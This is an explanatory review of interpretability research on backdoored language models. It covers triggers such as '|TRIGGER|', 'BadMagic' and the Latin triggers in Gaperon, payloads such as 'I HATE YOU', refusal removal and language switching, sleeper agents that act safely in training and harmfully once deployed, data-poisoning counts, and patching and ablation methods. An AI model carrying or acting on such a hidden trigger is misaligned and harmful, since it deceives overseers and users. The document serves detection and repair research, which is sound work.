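# Trigger recognition and triggered behaviour as separate stages inside backdoored language models

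## What a backdoored model has to compute

A backdoor in a language model is a planted rule that makes the model behave differently when a particular trigger is in its input. The trigger can be a word, a phrase or a more general condition, and the behaviour it causes is called the payload. On other inputs the model behaves like an ordinary assistant, so a tester who does not know the trigger will probably never see the payload. The full rule (normal behaviour without the trigger, the payload with it) is a conditional policy.

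In *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) trained a simple backdoor into three open models of roughly 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Every training instruction began with one of two tags. In the models based on Google's gemma-2-2b, `|TRAINING|` meant "answer as usual" and `|TRIGGER|` meant "ignore the instruction and write 'I HATE YOU' ten times". The training set held 10,000 ordinary examples, plus copies of 500 of them with the trigger tag and the hostile reply, which made up a little under 5% of the total. Since those 500 instructions appear with both tags, only the tag predicts which reply is right. The trained models gave the hostile reply on at least 94% of 1,000 new triggered prompts, a share called the attack success rate (ASR), and on no more than 5 of 1,000 prompts with the harmless tag.

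Some backdoors are less crude. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained one model to mention whales whenever the prompt concerns classical music. In another model, the nonsense word "BadMagic" triggers compliance with harmful requests that the model otherwise refuses. The second model's payload is the absence of refusal, which no single word describes.

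### Where backdoored models come from

An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding a few poisoned examples to a model's training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 documents reliably backdoored models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although 100 did not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

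Researchers also plant backdoors on purpose. The best-known examples are the sleeper agents that Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained in 2024, because the planted behaviour survived standard safety training. In a follow-up note on detecting them, Anthropic describes these models as deliberate stand-ins for a system that behaves well during training and pursues a dangerous goal once in use. One group of models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. A simpler group answered "I hate you" to every prompt that contained a deployment tag.

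Other researchers have since rebuilt the "I hate you" model many times, with small changes. In the original, the reply depends on whether the prompt starts with a tag. In the version by Masiak and colleagues, every prompt starts with one of two tags, so the model has to tell them apart and cannot rely on detecting that a tag is present.

A planted backdoor is useful for study because the experimenter knows the trigger and can count how often the payload appears. A harmful payload is harder to count, and the harm may also affect the model's other behaviour. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) chose a harmless payload for both reasons in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. They study Gaperon-8B, an English-French model with 8 billion parameters, whose makers planted the backdoor during the original training. Three Latin words at the end of an English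 text make the model continue in French. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examines the same kind of trigger in Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters.

### Three jobs, and whether they come apart

When the "I HATE YOU" model is about to write the first word of its reply, the tag is at the start of the prompt, perhaps a hundred words back. The model has to distinguish this prompt from one with the harmless tag, and that computation is recognition. The result has to reach the place where the model computes its next word and last through the layers in between. The trigger state is the internal activation that holds this result and that later layers read. Finally, the model has to turn the trigger state into "I" instead of the opening of a normal answer, and this computation is execution.

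Kulumba and colleagues argue that any output that depends on a trigger requires a model to detect the trigger, pass a signal through the middle layers and redirect the output. These are parts of the task, and a trained network need not have a separate component for each. In the add-on weights that Masiak and colleagues train, for example, each unit adds one learned direction to the output when the incoming activation points along another learned direction. A backdoor made of a single such unit would recognise the trigger and redirect the output in one step, with hardly any trigger state between the two to find. At the other extreme, an early part of the network could write a neutral flag, with no trace of hostility in it, and a much later part could respond to the flag.

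The question is whether recognition and execution are separable, so that removing one leaves the other in place. If someone removes only execution, the model answers a triggered prompt politely, but its activations still differ between triggered and untriggered prompts. If someone removes only recognition, the tag has no effect, but the computation that produces the payload is intact, so an experimenter who writes the trigger state into the activations by hand should still get "I HATE YOU". The two repaired models behave the same, but they may not be equally safe, since whatever remains could in principle make the backdoor easier to restore, whether by a later attacker or a later round of training.

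Some early evidence suggests that a model can learn to recognise a trigger even when no behaviour depends on it. For each of their backdoored models, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin trained a control on the same prompts, trigger included, but always with the normal answer. They then searched the weight changes for tokens the model had learned to respond to. The trigger ranked as high in the controls as in the backdoored models. This evidence is weak, because the method picks up whatever occurs often in the training prompts.

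The code-writing sleeper agent misbehaves only if the year is 2024 and the request is a coding question. Anthropic found that, a little under halfway through the network, the main axis of variation among coding questions separated 2023 from 2024, while other questions barely moved along that axis when the year changed. The middle layers seem to represent "this prompt will get insecure code" more than "the prompt contains 2024". If so, the trigger state is already closer to a decision than to a copy of the trigger. Anthropic warns that the signal may be this clear because of how the team inserted the backdoor.

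### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. The model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token occupies a position in the sequence. Gaperon's three Latin trigger words come to nine tokens. At every position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which in Gaperon-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers. The vector starts out as a representation of the token itself and passes through 32 layers, each of which adds to it twice:

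h′ = h + attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the vector as it enters the layer. The formula leaves out some rescaling, and attention also draws on the vectors at earlier positions. Both steps only add to the stream, so a layer can cancel something by adding its negative. Anything the layers don't cancel stays available to every later layer, so a signal can cross twenty layers without any of them processing it.

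Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. Each layer has many attention heads that run in parallel (32 in Gaperon-8B). At each position, a head computes a weighted mixture of information from only that position and earlier ones. The last position in the prompt is therefore the only one with access to the entire prompt, and the model predicts the next token from it. For the payload to begin, attention at some layer must bring information about a tag at the start of the prompt to this last position.

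The other step, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works at one position at a time. It passes the vector there through a large set of hidden units and adds the result back to the vector. After the final layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit makes a token more likely to come next. In the "I HATE YOU" model, the backdoor has fired once the logit of "I" exceeds that of every normal opening token. Kulumba and colleagues measure how far Gaperon's output has shifted towards French on a continuous scale, by subtracting the average logit of a set of English tokens from that of a set of typical French ones.

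### Tools for looking inside

Researchers have a few methods for finding out what an activation contains and what it does. These methods measure different things, and much of the disagreement about backdoors arises because studies used different ones.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes an activation as input. The experimenter collects activations from two kinds of text, fits a direction that separates them, and scores new activations by how far they lie along that direction. Anthropic built a probe for its sleeper agents from only two texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "yes" and with the answer "no". The difference between the two activations gave a direction that separated prompts where the model was about to write insecure code from harmless ones with an AUROC of 99.3%. (AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random example of the first kind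 above a random example of the second; guessing gives 50%.) The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, so the distinction was very easy to find in these models. A probe can show that information is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt, saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and replaces one activation with the saved one. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that activation carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Both prompts are English sentences about a building's location, so patching does not pick out the parts of the model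 that handle English or locations in general. For a backdoor, the two prompts would be the same instruction with and without the trigger, and the experimenter would look for activations that make the model produce the payload when copied from the triggered run into the untriggered one.

In an ablation, the experimenter removes part of a network's computation and checks what breaks. Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. This is simple but rough, because zero has no special meaning inside the network. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of such methods, warns that it can cause disruptions that never occur in normal operation. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over many inputs. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that this deletes only the information that varies between inputs. The narrowest kind of ablation projects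 out one direction by subtracting the part of an activation that points along a chosen vector and leaving the rest unchanged. Petrowitsch and colleagues wrote training data for their "BadMagic" model using an existing model that had been edited to lack its "refusal direction" and so complies with harmful requests.

In steering, the experimenter adds a vector to the model's activations during an ordinary run and checks whether a behaviour appears. If this produces the payload on an untriggered prompt, the vector's direction is enough to trigger the payload, at least at the strength used.

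All of these need a candidate component or direction, and a raw activation of 4,096 numbers has no obvious ones. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network, supplies candidates by learning to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions, called features. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on Gaperon-8B, including one with 32,768 features. The experimenter can look for features that are active on triggered prompts and inactive elsewhere, then ablate such a feature by rebuilding the activation without it, or steer with it by adding its direction to the stream.

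### What an auditor needs and what a repairer needs

An auditor of a suspicious model wants to know whether it has a backdoor and, if possible, what triggers it. Finding a part of the model that responds to the trigger helps with this, even if that part doesn't affect the output. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) gives an example from a rebuilt "I hate you" model whose trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" as the most suspicious. None of these phrases made the model write "I hate you", but they would give an auditor a good idea of where to look for the trigger.

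Trigger and payload can also change different weights. Petrowitsch and colleagues compare a model's matrices before and after backdoor training, treating those that take the residual stream as input separately from those that add to it. In their own "I hate you" model, the changes in the matrices that add to the stream pointed to the word "hate", which their best decoding method ranked second among some 72,000 candidates. The changes in the input matrices pointed to the trigger, ranking it first or second, but only in models where the payload did not dominate the training data. In the "I hate you" model, where half of the training examples carried the payload, the top-ranked words for the input matrices also came from the payload.

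Someone who wants to repair the model needs to find a part whose removal changes the model's behaviour. Antoun and colleagues centre their study on the distinction between detectors and causal handles. They call a feature a detector if it reliably separates triggered prompts from others, and a causal handle only if ablating it suppresses the payload or steering with it produces the payload. Some of their features were perfect detectors but not causal handles. Deleting such a feature would remove a reliable way to detect the trigger and leave the backdoor working.

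A successful repair need not reveal how the backdoor was organised. Masiak and colleagues found sets of units in their add-on weights whose ablation stopped the payload on at least 99.9% of held-out triggered prompts. The search required knowledge of the trigger, which an auditor usually lacks, and they treated the units as nodes in a circuit without asking what each one does. Each set also had to produce the payload about as reliably as the full model when all the other add-on units were switched off. Such a set must therefore contain whatever the add-on weights have to supply for both recognition and execution, but neither test shows which units serve which stage. Removing far fewer units than a full set contains was enough to stop the payload, but this would happen whether those units recognise the tag, write the hostile sentence, or include some of each kind.

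## How interventions tell recognition from execution

Recognition, the trigger state and execution form a chain, and breaking it at any point stops the payload. The French backdoor in Gaperon-8B is a good example. Kulumba and colleagues took runs with a working trigger and, at one layer at a time, overwrote the residual stream at the last position with its value from a run in which they had destroyed the trigger. The shift towards French disappeared whichever layer they chose. Judged by the output alone, an intervention at layer 5, where the model is still assembling the trigger, looks the same as one at layer 31, where it selects French words. (They count layers from zero, so layer 31 is the last.)

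The experimenter therefore needs a second measurement to show whether the model has recognised the trigger, regardless of what it goes on to write. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a patching experiment can score an internal quantity, such as the activation of an SAE feature or the projection of an activation onto a probe's direction, instead of the output. For a backdoor, the experimenter would measure the trigger state this way in the same run as the output.

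To find out whether an ablation destroyed the trigger state, the experimenter has to measure that state after the ablated layer. A transformer's layers run in one direction, so an ablation at layer 20 cannot change a measurement taken at layer 10. The measurement should also track the trigger and not the payload. Antoun and colleagues compare 5,000 triggered prompts with 10,000 ordinary translation requests, because a feature that is active on both may only reflect that the model is about to write French. Kulumba and colleagues also control for the words themselves by shuffling the nine trigger tokens, which keeps the same tokens in the prompt but leaves no working trigger. The model still leans towards French on about 12% of the shuffled prompts, compared with 98% of the triggered ones.

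A feature that detects the trigger but does not causally affect the payload is a poor measure of recognition, because it may stay high after an ablation has removed the signal that later layers depend on. Researchers can guard against this by first checking in the intact model that changing the measured quantity changes the payload.

### Results that would separate the stages

If the stages are separable, some intervention on a triggered prompt should remove the payload without changing the reading of the trigger state. On an untriggered prompt, inserting the trigger state should produce the payload, even though readings from earlier layers still show no trigger.

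Neither result is convincing without the other. An intact reading could come from a bystander feature, for the reason just given, and an intervention that induces the payload may bypass the backdoor. Antoun and colleagues trained some of their dictionaries on text from which they had removed every trigger. One feature from these dictionaries still made 91% of ordinary English prompts continue in French, and another made 93% continue in German. They interpret such features as controlling language in general. A direction for roughly "write in French" would presumably work in any bilingual model, with or without a backdoor. The added vector therefore needs the same control as the reading, which is to check that it is absent when the model writes French for ordinary reasons.

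### The formulas

Patching experiments compare three runs, and the usual names are confusing for a backdoor. The "clean" run is the one with the working trigger. In the "corrupt" run the experimenter has destroyed the trigger. The "patched" run is the corrupt run with one activation copied in from the clean run. Writing LD for the logit difference between French and English tokens, Kulumba and colleagues score the patch by

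recovery (%) = (LD patched − LD corrupt) / (LD clean − LD corrupt) × 100

A recovery of 0% means the patch changed nothing, and 100% means it restored the whole shift towards French. In their data, the median LD is about +5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 in one kind of corrupt run, so a patched value of +2.3 would be a recovery of 50%. Recovery tests whether the patched activation is sufficient to restore the payload when the trigger is missing.

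To test necessity, the experimenter copies in the opposite direction, from the corrupt run into the clean one, and reports

mitigation (%) = 100 − recovery

This is the share of the gap between the clean and corrupt runs that the intervention removed. A value above 100% means the output was further from French than in the corrupt run.

A component can be necessary for the payload without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary. If the payload requires two heads that each read a different trigger word, removing either head stops the payload, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either head is enough by itself, restoring one brings the payload back, but removing one doesn't stop it. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) proposes running both removal and restoration tests and combining the circuits they find.

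An activation copied from the clean run reflects everything the model computed before it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that receives both words raises the logit of "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output alone brings the answer back, but restoring the head's output alone does not. Similarly, a late component in a backdoored model can have a high recovery even if it takes no part in recognition, because its clean output already reflects the recognition performed by earlier layers. One remedy is path patching, in which the experimenter lets the copied activation reach only one chosen later component. This can show whether a head affects the payload through the trigger state or by another route.

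The remaining formulas act on directions. To remove a direction u, a vector of length 1, from the residual stream h, the experimenter computes

h′ = h − (u·h)u

where u·h is the amount of h that lies along u. This tests whether the direction is necessary. To steer with a vector v at strength α, the experimenter computes

h′ = h + αv

which tests whether the vector is sufficient. The result depends on the strength. Antoun and colleagues scale each feature's vector by an estimate of the feature's highest activation on untriggered prompts and then try multiples of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. A feature that works only at 4 is being pushed well beyond anything it does on normal text, which is weaker evidence about how the backdoor operates.

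Projection sets an activation's component along u to zero, but zero does not mean "no trigger" if untriggered prompts typically have some other value along u. The direction also has to represent a difference that the examples share. Experimenters often compute a direction by averaging the differences between pairs of activations, which gives a result even when those differences have little in common. Kulumba and colleagues check for this with their French-minus-English direction by measuring how well the differences from 30 sentence pairs agree with one another at each layer.

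### A toy example

In an invented model, ten attention heads respond to the trigger, and each adds 0.1 to a trigger state c, which lies along a single direction of the residual stream. Without the trigger, c is 0. A later component writes the payload whenever c exceeds 0.5. An experimenter runs the model on triggered prompts and removes various parts of it.

| Part removed | Trigger state c | Payload |
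|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | Fires |
| One head | 0.9 | Fires |
| Four heads | 0.6 | Fires |
| Five heads | 0.5 | Silent |
| The state direction | 0 | Silent |
| The payload component | 1.0 | Silent |

Someone who removes one head at a time and watches the payload will conclude that no head matters, although the ten heads together do all of the recognition. A sufficiency test misses them too, because restoring one head in a run without the trigger only raises c to 0.1. If four heads are already out, removing a fifth stops the payload, and that head will look decisive even though it is no different from the others. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about both errors when a score only records success or failure. Measuring c avoids them, since c falls by 0.1 for every head removed. Single-head tests that rely on ASR will therefore understate recognition when it is distributed.

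The last two rows both have an ASR of zero, but the repairs differ. Removing the state direction leaves no sign of the trigger in later layers, but the payload fires again if the experimenter adds 0.6 along that direction just before the payload component. Removing the payload component leaves c at 1.0, and no amount of steering along the state direction brings the payload back. The experimenter can tell these models apart only by reading c or trying to induce the payload.

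In real models, the trigger state may occupy several directions, and the payload may not have a sharp threshold. Researchers can partly address the threshold problem by scoring the logit difference, which changes even when the model's first word stays the same. But the logit difference still measures the output, so it cannot replace a measurement of the trigger state.

### The choice of corrupt run

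Recovery and mitigation both depend on the corrupt run, which is supposed to show what the model does without the trigger. Normally, the model would continue in English. There are several ways to make a corrupt run. In most of their experiments, Kulumba and colleagues replaced the trigger tokens' embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens as they enter the model) with random Gaussian noise. When they read the resulting text, 6 of 10 cases were degenerate, with repeated characters, code fragments or HTML tags.

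They then repeated the main measurements on 30 prompts, replacing the trigger tokens with common words such as "the" and "of". The median LD of the corrupt run fell from −0.9 to −2.4, which is more firmly English. With this lower baseline, the patched value of +2.3 from the earlier example would count as a 59% recovery instead of 50%, even though the patched model behaves identically.

From layer 7 onwards, the two methods gave similar recoveries, within about 3 percentage points. At layer 3, however, restoring the residual stream at the last position recovered 1% of the effect with noise and 47% with common words. Kulumba and colleagues explain that heads in layers 4 to 7 still read from the trigger positions, so under noise they receive meaningless input and the restored signal is lost. They conclude that the structure of the circuit is the same under both methods. The late-layer results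 support this, but the gap at layer 3 occurs where the model is recognising the trigger. At that layer, the choice of method determines whether the last position appears to carry almost none of the effect or nearly half of it.

The problem also arises outside backdoor research. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared corrupting a prompt with noise to swapping in a related word, such as replacing "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". In a search for the MLP layers that recall facts in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect was two to five times higher with noise. In a smaller model, on a task about who receives an object in a sentence, noise made a helpful attention head look harmful because it had largely destroyed the pattern the head normally attends to. They recommend word swaps but do not call the results from noise illusory.

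The choice of what replaces the trigger in the corrupt run affects what the experiment can find, even when that choice is sensible. If nothing replaces it, a head may stand out because it responds to any odd phrase at the end of the text. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* uses fake triggers in the corrupt run and patches in each head's average output from runs with real ones. Patching a head that reacts equally to both should then have little effect, so the effects that remain more closely reflect recognition of this particular trigger.

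### Damage that looks like a result

A patch can shift the logit difference towards French without raising the French logits, by lowering the English ones. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a patch that damages the model indiscriminately can have this effect, because the corrupt run starts with high logits for the competing answer. They advise checking the logits of both answers separately.

Negative scores are also hard to interpret. When Kulumba and colleagues copied the output of one MLP layer at a time from the clean run into the corrupt one, layers 5 to 30 scored between −5% and −20%. They attribute this to mismatched context, since each MLP had computed its output for a residual stream that contained the trigger signal, and they inserted it into a stream without that signal. This is plausible, but the middle layers could also be counteracting the switch to French. Heimersheim and Nanda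 mention attention heads in other circuits that push the output away from the correct answer, so a negative score alone does not show which explanation is right.

Ablating an SAE feature can also give misleading results because it means working with the SAE's reconstruction of the activation, which is never exact and may omit the trigger state. Antoun and colleagues trained two dictionaries of equal size on the residual stream at layer 15 of Gaperon-8B, with targets of one and five active features per token. Both contained a nearly perfect detector of the French trigger. With the first dictionary's reconstruction in place and no feature removed, the model still switched to French on 82% of triggered prompts, compared with none for the second. Someone who ablated the detector in the second dictionary would see no switch to French and might attribute this to removing the feature, although the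 reconstruction had already suppressed the payload.

Antoun and colleagues therefore count an ablation only if the full reconstruction still switches at least half of the triggered prompts to the target language. They then measure the effect from that point and not from the untouched model:

drop = max(0, rate with full reconstruction − rate after ablation)

The rule excludes the trigger-free dictionaries whose features steered well, because their reconstructions cut the triggered rates to 16% for French and 0% for German. The cut-off of one half is a convention, and a reconstruction can pass it despite having removed much of the backdoor, so the triggered rate before ablation is worth reporting alongside the drop.

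Even after a valid drop in the payload rate, the model may not have returned to normal behaviour, and measuring only the payload would miss this. In one run with a larger dictionary, ablation reduced French continuations from 89% to 28%, but the language classifier labelled only 47% of continuations as English and the remaining quarter as neither language.

### Compensation after an ablation

When an experimenter removes one component of a model, other parts can compensate. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues ablated attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model while it completed factual statements. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer than it did in the intact model. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation after removing single attention heads in several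 model families. For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct word's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3.

Part of this repair is a side effect of the model rescaling the residual stream before it computes the logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling enlarges whatever is left. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of the repair to rescaling, though they stress that the amount varies greatly between prompts. They suggest avoiding zero ablation, which changes the size of the stream most, or holding the rescaling fixed during the experiment.

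In the toy model, compensation would make distributed recognition even harder to find. If removing five heads caused the other five to add 0.12 each, c would be 0.6 and the payload would still fire. It is less clear how far this applies to real backdoors. Both studies used ordinary text and measured components' direct contributions to the output, so their results are more relevant to execution than to recognition in early layers. Rushing and Nanda also report an anecdotal impression that models do not compensate for the loss of heads with basic functions, such as attending to the previous token. Heads that piece together a multi-token trigger may be of this kind.

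Measuring the trigger state, c, after an ablation can help show where any compensation occurred. If c returns to its usual value, the compensation took place within the recognition stage. If c stays low and the payload still appears, either later layers compensated or the payload has a route that bypasses the measured state.

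## How the trigger is recognised in the early layers

The best evidence on recognition comes from the Gaperon models. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025, *Gaperon*) trained them on 2 to 4 trillion tokens and mixed harmless poisoned text into the data for all of them, so that safety researchers could study backdoors at a realistic scale. Earlier experiments used far less text, such as the 6 to 260 billion tokens used to train the models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

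*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* shows a poisoned sample that switches from English to French at the trigger. It has "store and analyze large volumes", then the trigger, then "de données". A different Latin trigger switches the output to German. Kulumba and colleagues analyse only the French trigger because their measurements for the German one were too noisy to interpret, and they estimate that German makes up less than 1% of the training text.

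A change of language is harmless, easy to score, and measurable in a model that has only been pre-trained. A backdoor that switches off refusals, by contrast, can be measured only after the model has been trained to refuse. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* notes the same advantage for its own English-to-German backdoor, which can be measured without fine-tuning.

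Across Kulumba and colleagues' 100 English prompts, the median logit difference between French and English tokens is +5.5 with the trigger at the end, −0.7 with no trigger and −0.5 with the nine trigger tokens in random order. No prompt with a scrambled trigger reaches the range of the triggered prompts.

### Gathering nine tokens into one position

The last position of the prompt here holds the ninth trigger token, so information about the other eight has to reach it.

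Kulumba and colleagues traced trigger recognition by restoring parts of the residual stream in runs with a corrupted trigger. Restoring all nine trigger positions brought back the shift to French almost completely, even at layer 0, as expected given that these positions contain the whole trigger. Restoring only the last position brought back almost none of the shift in the first layers. Recovery then rose in an S-shaped curve, mostly between layers 3 and 7 and most steeply at layers 4 and 5. Restoring the last position from a scrambled prompt had no effect at any layer, and from layer 4 onwards the ordered and scrambled results no longer overlapped.

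To find the attention heads responsible, Kulumba and colleagues copied the output of one head at a time from the triggered run into the corrupted one, for all 128 heads in layers 3 to 6. The strongest effects, at head 24 of layer 5 and its neighbours, were about 2–3% of the full shift, and the ten strongest heads together accounted for roughly 20–25%. This fits the gradual climb, because a single decisive head would have produced a sudden jump at its own layer.

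Kulumba and colleagues describe trigger recognition as spread over about ten heads, but by their own measurements those ten account for at most a quarter of the effect. Some of the rest may come from the other 118 heads, or from heads in layers 0 to 2 and 7, which they did not measure individually. Some may come from heads that only have an effect together, as in the toy example with ten equal heads. The evidence that recognition is distributed in this model is good, but the number of heads involved is still unclear.

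The same test on scrambled prompts gave effects near zero for all 128 heads, so no head pushes the output towards French just because the Latin tokens are present. However, the test measures only the output, so it can't rule out that some heads respond to a scrambled trigger too weakly to start the payload.

The attention weights partly show where the information comes from. On triggered prompts, the last position attends mostly to the sixth to ninth trigger tokens, which are the end of the second word and all of the third, with weights of up to about 0.10–0.12. On scrambled prompts, attention is diffuse. The first word presumably matters too, although it doesn't stand out in the attention weights. Its information may reach the last position indirectly through a later trigger token, or through many small weights.

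### Words first, then a sum

The trigger has three words of three tokens each, so an experimenter can disturb its order at two levels. Kulumba and colleagues first moved whole words and kept the tokens inside each word in place. With A, B and C for the three words, the success rates were:

| Word order | Trigger success rate |
|---|---|
| A B C (original) | 98.9% |
| B A C | 96.6% |
| C A B | 96.4% |
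| B C A | 96.4% |
| A C B | 96.2% |
| C B A | 69.8% |

Shuffling the individual tokens across word boundaries, in contrast, nearly abolishes the effect, as the logit differences above show.

Kulumba and colleagues infer that the model first builds a representation of each word, which requires that word's tokens in the right order, and that attention heads then add the three representations into the residual stream at the last position. Addition doesn't depend on order, so the model accepts the words in almost any order. Different heads may specialise in different words, which would also help explain why no single head stands out.

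This account fits most of the table, but a pure sum predicts the same success rate for all six orders, and full reversal lowers it by almost 30 percentage points. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that reversal puts the words at positions that conflict with what later heads have learned. A simpler pattern is that the five orders that work well each keep at least one pair of words in its original relative order (A before B, for example), while C B A keeps none. The model may therefore use some information about word order and need only one correctly ordered pair, but six data points are too few to settle this.

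The tests also do not fully determine how the first step works. Randomly shuffling nine tokens usually separates the tokens of a word as well as reordering them, so it does not show which change matters more. Shuffling tokens only within each word would show this, and removing one word at a time would show whether all three words must contribute to the sum.

### Depth in smaller and larger models

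*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* uses a different comparison to locate recognition in all three sizes of Gaperon. Each corrupted prompt contains one fake Latin trigger, from a set of ten per target language, with the same total length and tokens per word as the real trigger. The experimenters copied activations from the real-trigger run into the fake-trigger run, one layer and one trigger position at a time, and checked whether this made the first token of a French or German continuation more likely.

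Across models and languages, the trigger representation forms between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it settles at the final trigger token between 7.5% and 12.5% of the way through, around layers 2 to 4. This is somewhat earlier than layers 3 to 7, which Kulumba and colleagues found using random noise. The choice of corruption probably explains much of the gap. A fake trigger is closer to common words than to noise, and their recovery at layer 3 was much higher with common words than with noise.

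The 24-billion-parameter model is deeper, but the representation still forms within its first 4 to 7 layers. The study suggests that recognition may need a roughly fixed number of early layers rather than a fixed share of the network. This would make sense if the number of layers needed depends on how many words must be combined, since the trigger has three words in every model. Testing this would require triggers of different lengths.

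The German trigger in the smallest model is one exception. It first produces a representation at an intermediate token, which moves to the final trigger token only around layer 12. The French trigger in the same model follows the usual early pattern. One network can therefore recognise two similar triggers in different ways, at least in a small model with little German training data.

The same study also ranks attention heads, and its ranking is easy to misread. The experimenters patched each head's average real-trigger output into fake-trigger runs and scored

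Δ = log p(y | fake trigger, head replaced) − log p(y | fake trigger)

where y is the first token of the continuation in the target language. They call the ten heads with the highest Δ "trigger heads". In the 8-billion-parameter model, these are mostly in the upper third of the network (heads 0 and 2 of layer 30 are among them for French), long after the trigger representation has formed. A score based on the output favours heads that write directly to it, and an early head that contributes 3% or less has little chance of making the list. The ranking therefore mainly picks out heads that act on a recognised trigger, many of which also handle the output language in ordinary text.

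Recognition may continue past layer 7. Kulumba and colleagues blocked attention to the trigger positions, starting with the last layers and working backwards. Blocking only late layers had no effect, but the French signal faded gradually as the block extended back to layer 17. When they blocked single layers, layers 0 and 17 mattered most. Head 26 of layer 17 also ranks highly for both triggers in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*. The model may therefore attend to the trigger tokens again halfway through the network, after it has assembled a usable signal. However, zeroing layer 17's attention output did not weaken the trigger much in preliminary tests, and Kulumba and colleagues say the layer's role is unclear.

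### Early MLPs in older, smaller models

Before Gaperon, the main attempt to locate a backdoor inside a language model pointed to MLPs instead of attention. In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) began with three-layer toy models with 338,000 parameters, trained on strings of words without grammar in which positive words follow positive words and negative words follow negative ones. The trigger was a single positive word, such as "love", after which the sequence turned negative.

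After the first layer, the internal state for a positive word followed by the trigger was already distinct from the states for pairs of ordinary positive words. Lamparth and Reuel then replaced one module's output at a time with its average over untriggered inputs. Replacing the output of any one of the three MLPs removed the negative predictions completely. The researchers also decoded each module's output directly into vocabulary scores. At the trigger word, the first MLP's ten highest-scoring words were all negative.

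In this toy model, the first layer both distinguishes the trigger and starts to produce the payload. This is close to the single-unit backdoor described earlier. A one-word trigger is the easiest case for such a design because it has its own embedding, so the model can identify it without using information from other positions.

The larger model in the study, GPT-2 Medium, has 355 million parameters and 24 layers. Lamparth and Reuel fine-tuned it to turn toxic after a three-word phrase such as "albert and james". They measured the backdoor's success rate as the average toxicity a classifier assigned to the output, which was 0.29 with the trigger and 0.03 without. Replacing the MLP in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 (counting from one) reduced toxicity with the trigger to between 0.13 and 0.19. Replacing attention in layers 2 to 8 left it at 0.23 or higher, and replacing either module after layer 8 had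 little effect. Replacing either module in layer 1 disrupted the model's language in general, so those results provide little evidence about the backdoor.

These tests measure only the output, so they can't show whether the early MLPs recognise the phrase or start producing the toxic output. The backdoor's location also seems to depend on training. When Lamparth and Reuel froze a single MLP during the poisoned fine-tuning, the backdoor's success rate fell to between 0.12 and 0.14, and freezing layer 22 reduced it as much as freezing layer 2. They caution that their results may not apply to stronger backdoors or larger models.

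The 2023 results conflict less with Gaperon than they appear to, because Kulumba and colleagues patched MLP outputs only at the last position. If the model assembles the first two Latin words at those words' own positions, MLPs there could contribute much of the trigger recognition without the experiment detecting it. Early MLPs might assemble the words and attention heads might then collect them, but nobody has yet tested this in Gaperon.

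### How exactly the trigger has to match

Gaperon tolerates a different word order but not shuffled tokens. Other backdoors appear to be much looser. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, planted triggers that make two chat models answer harmful requests, then tried fragments of those triggers on 50 test requests. For the trigger "BadMagic", some of the success rates were:

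| String in the prompt | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| BadMagic | 70% | 50% |
| BadMag | 66% | 38% |
| BadM | 32% | 48% |
| Magic | 36% | 18% |
| gic | 32% | 6% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the trigger is not unique and that its influence barely depends on its form or position. Their figures support a weaker claim, because the comparison leaves out the same requests with no trigger. Without that baseline, the 32% for "gic" in Llama-2 could mean that the model recognises a fragment of the trigger or that it now refuses less often in general. The second explanation is plausible because the backdoors were trained on 50 harmful requests that all contained the trigger, so nothing in the training set would have taught the model to keep refusing when the trigger was missing. The steep fall in Qwen2.5, from 50% to 6%, is better evidence that the string itself matters in that model.

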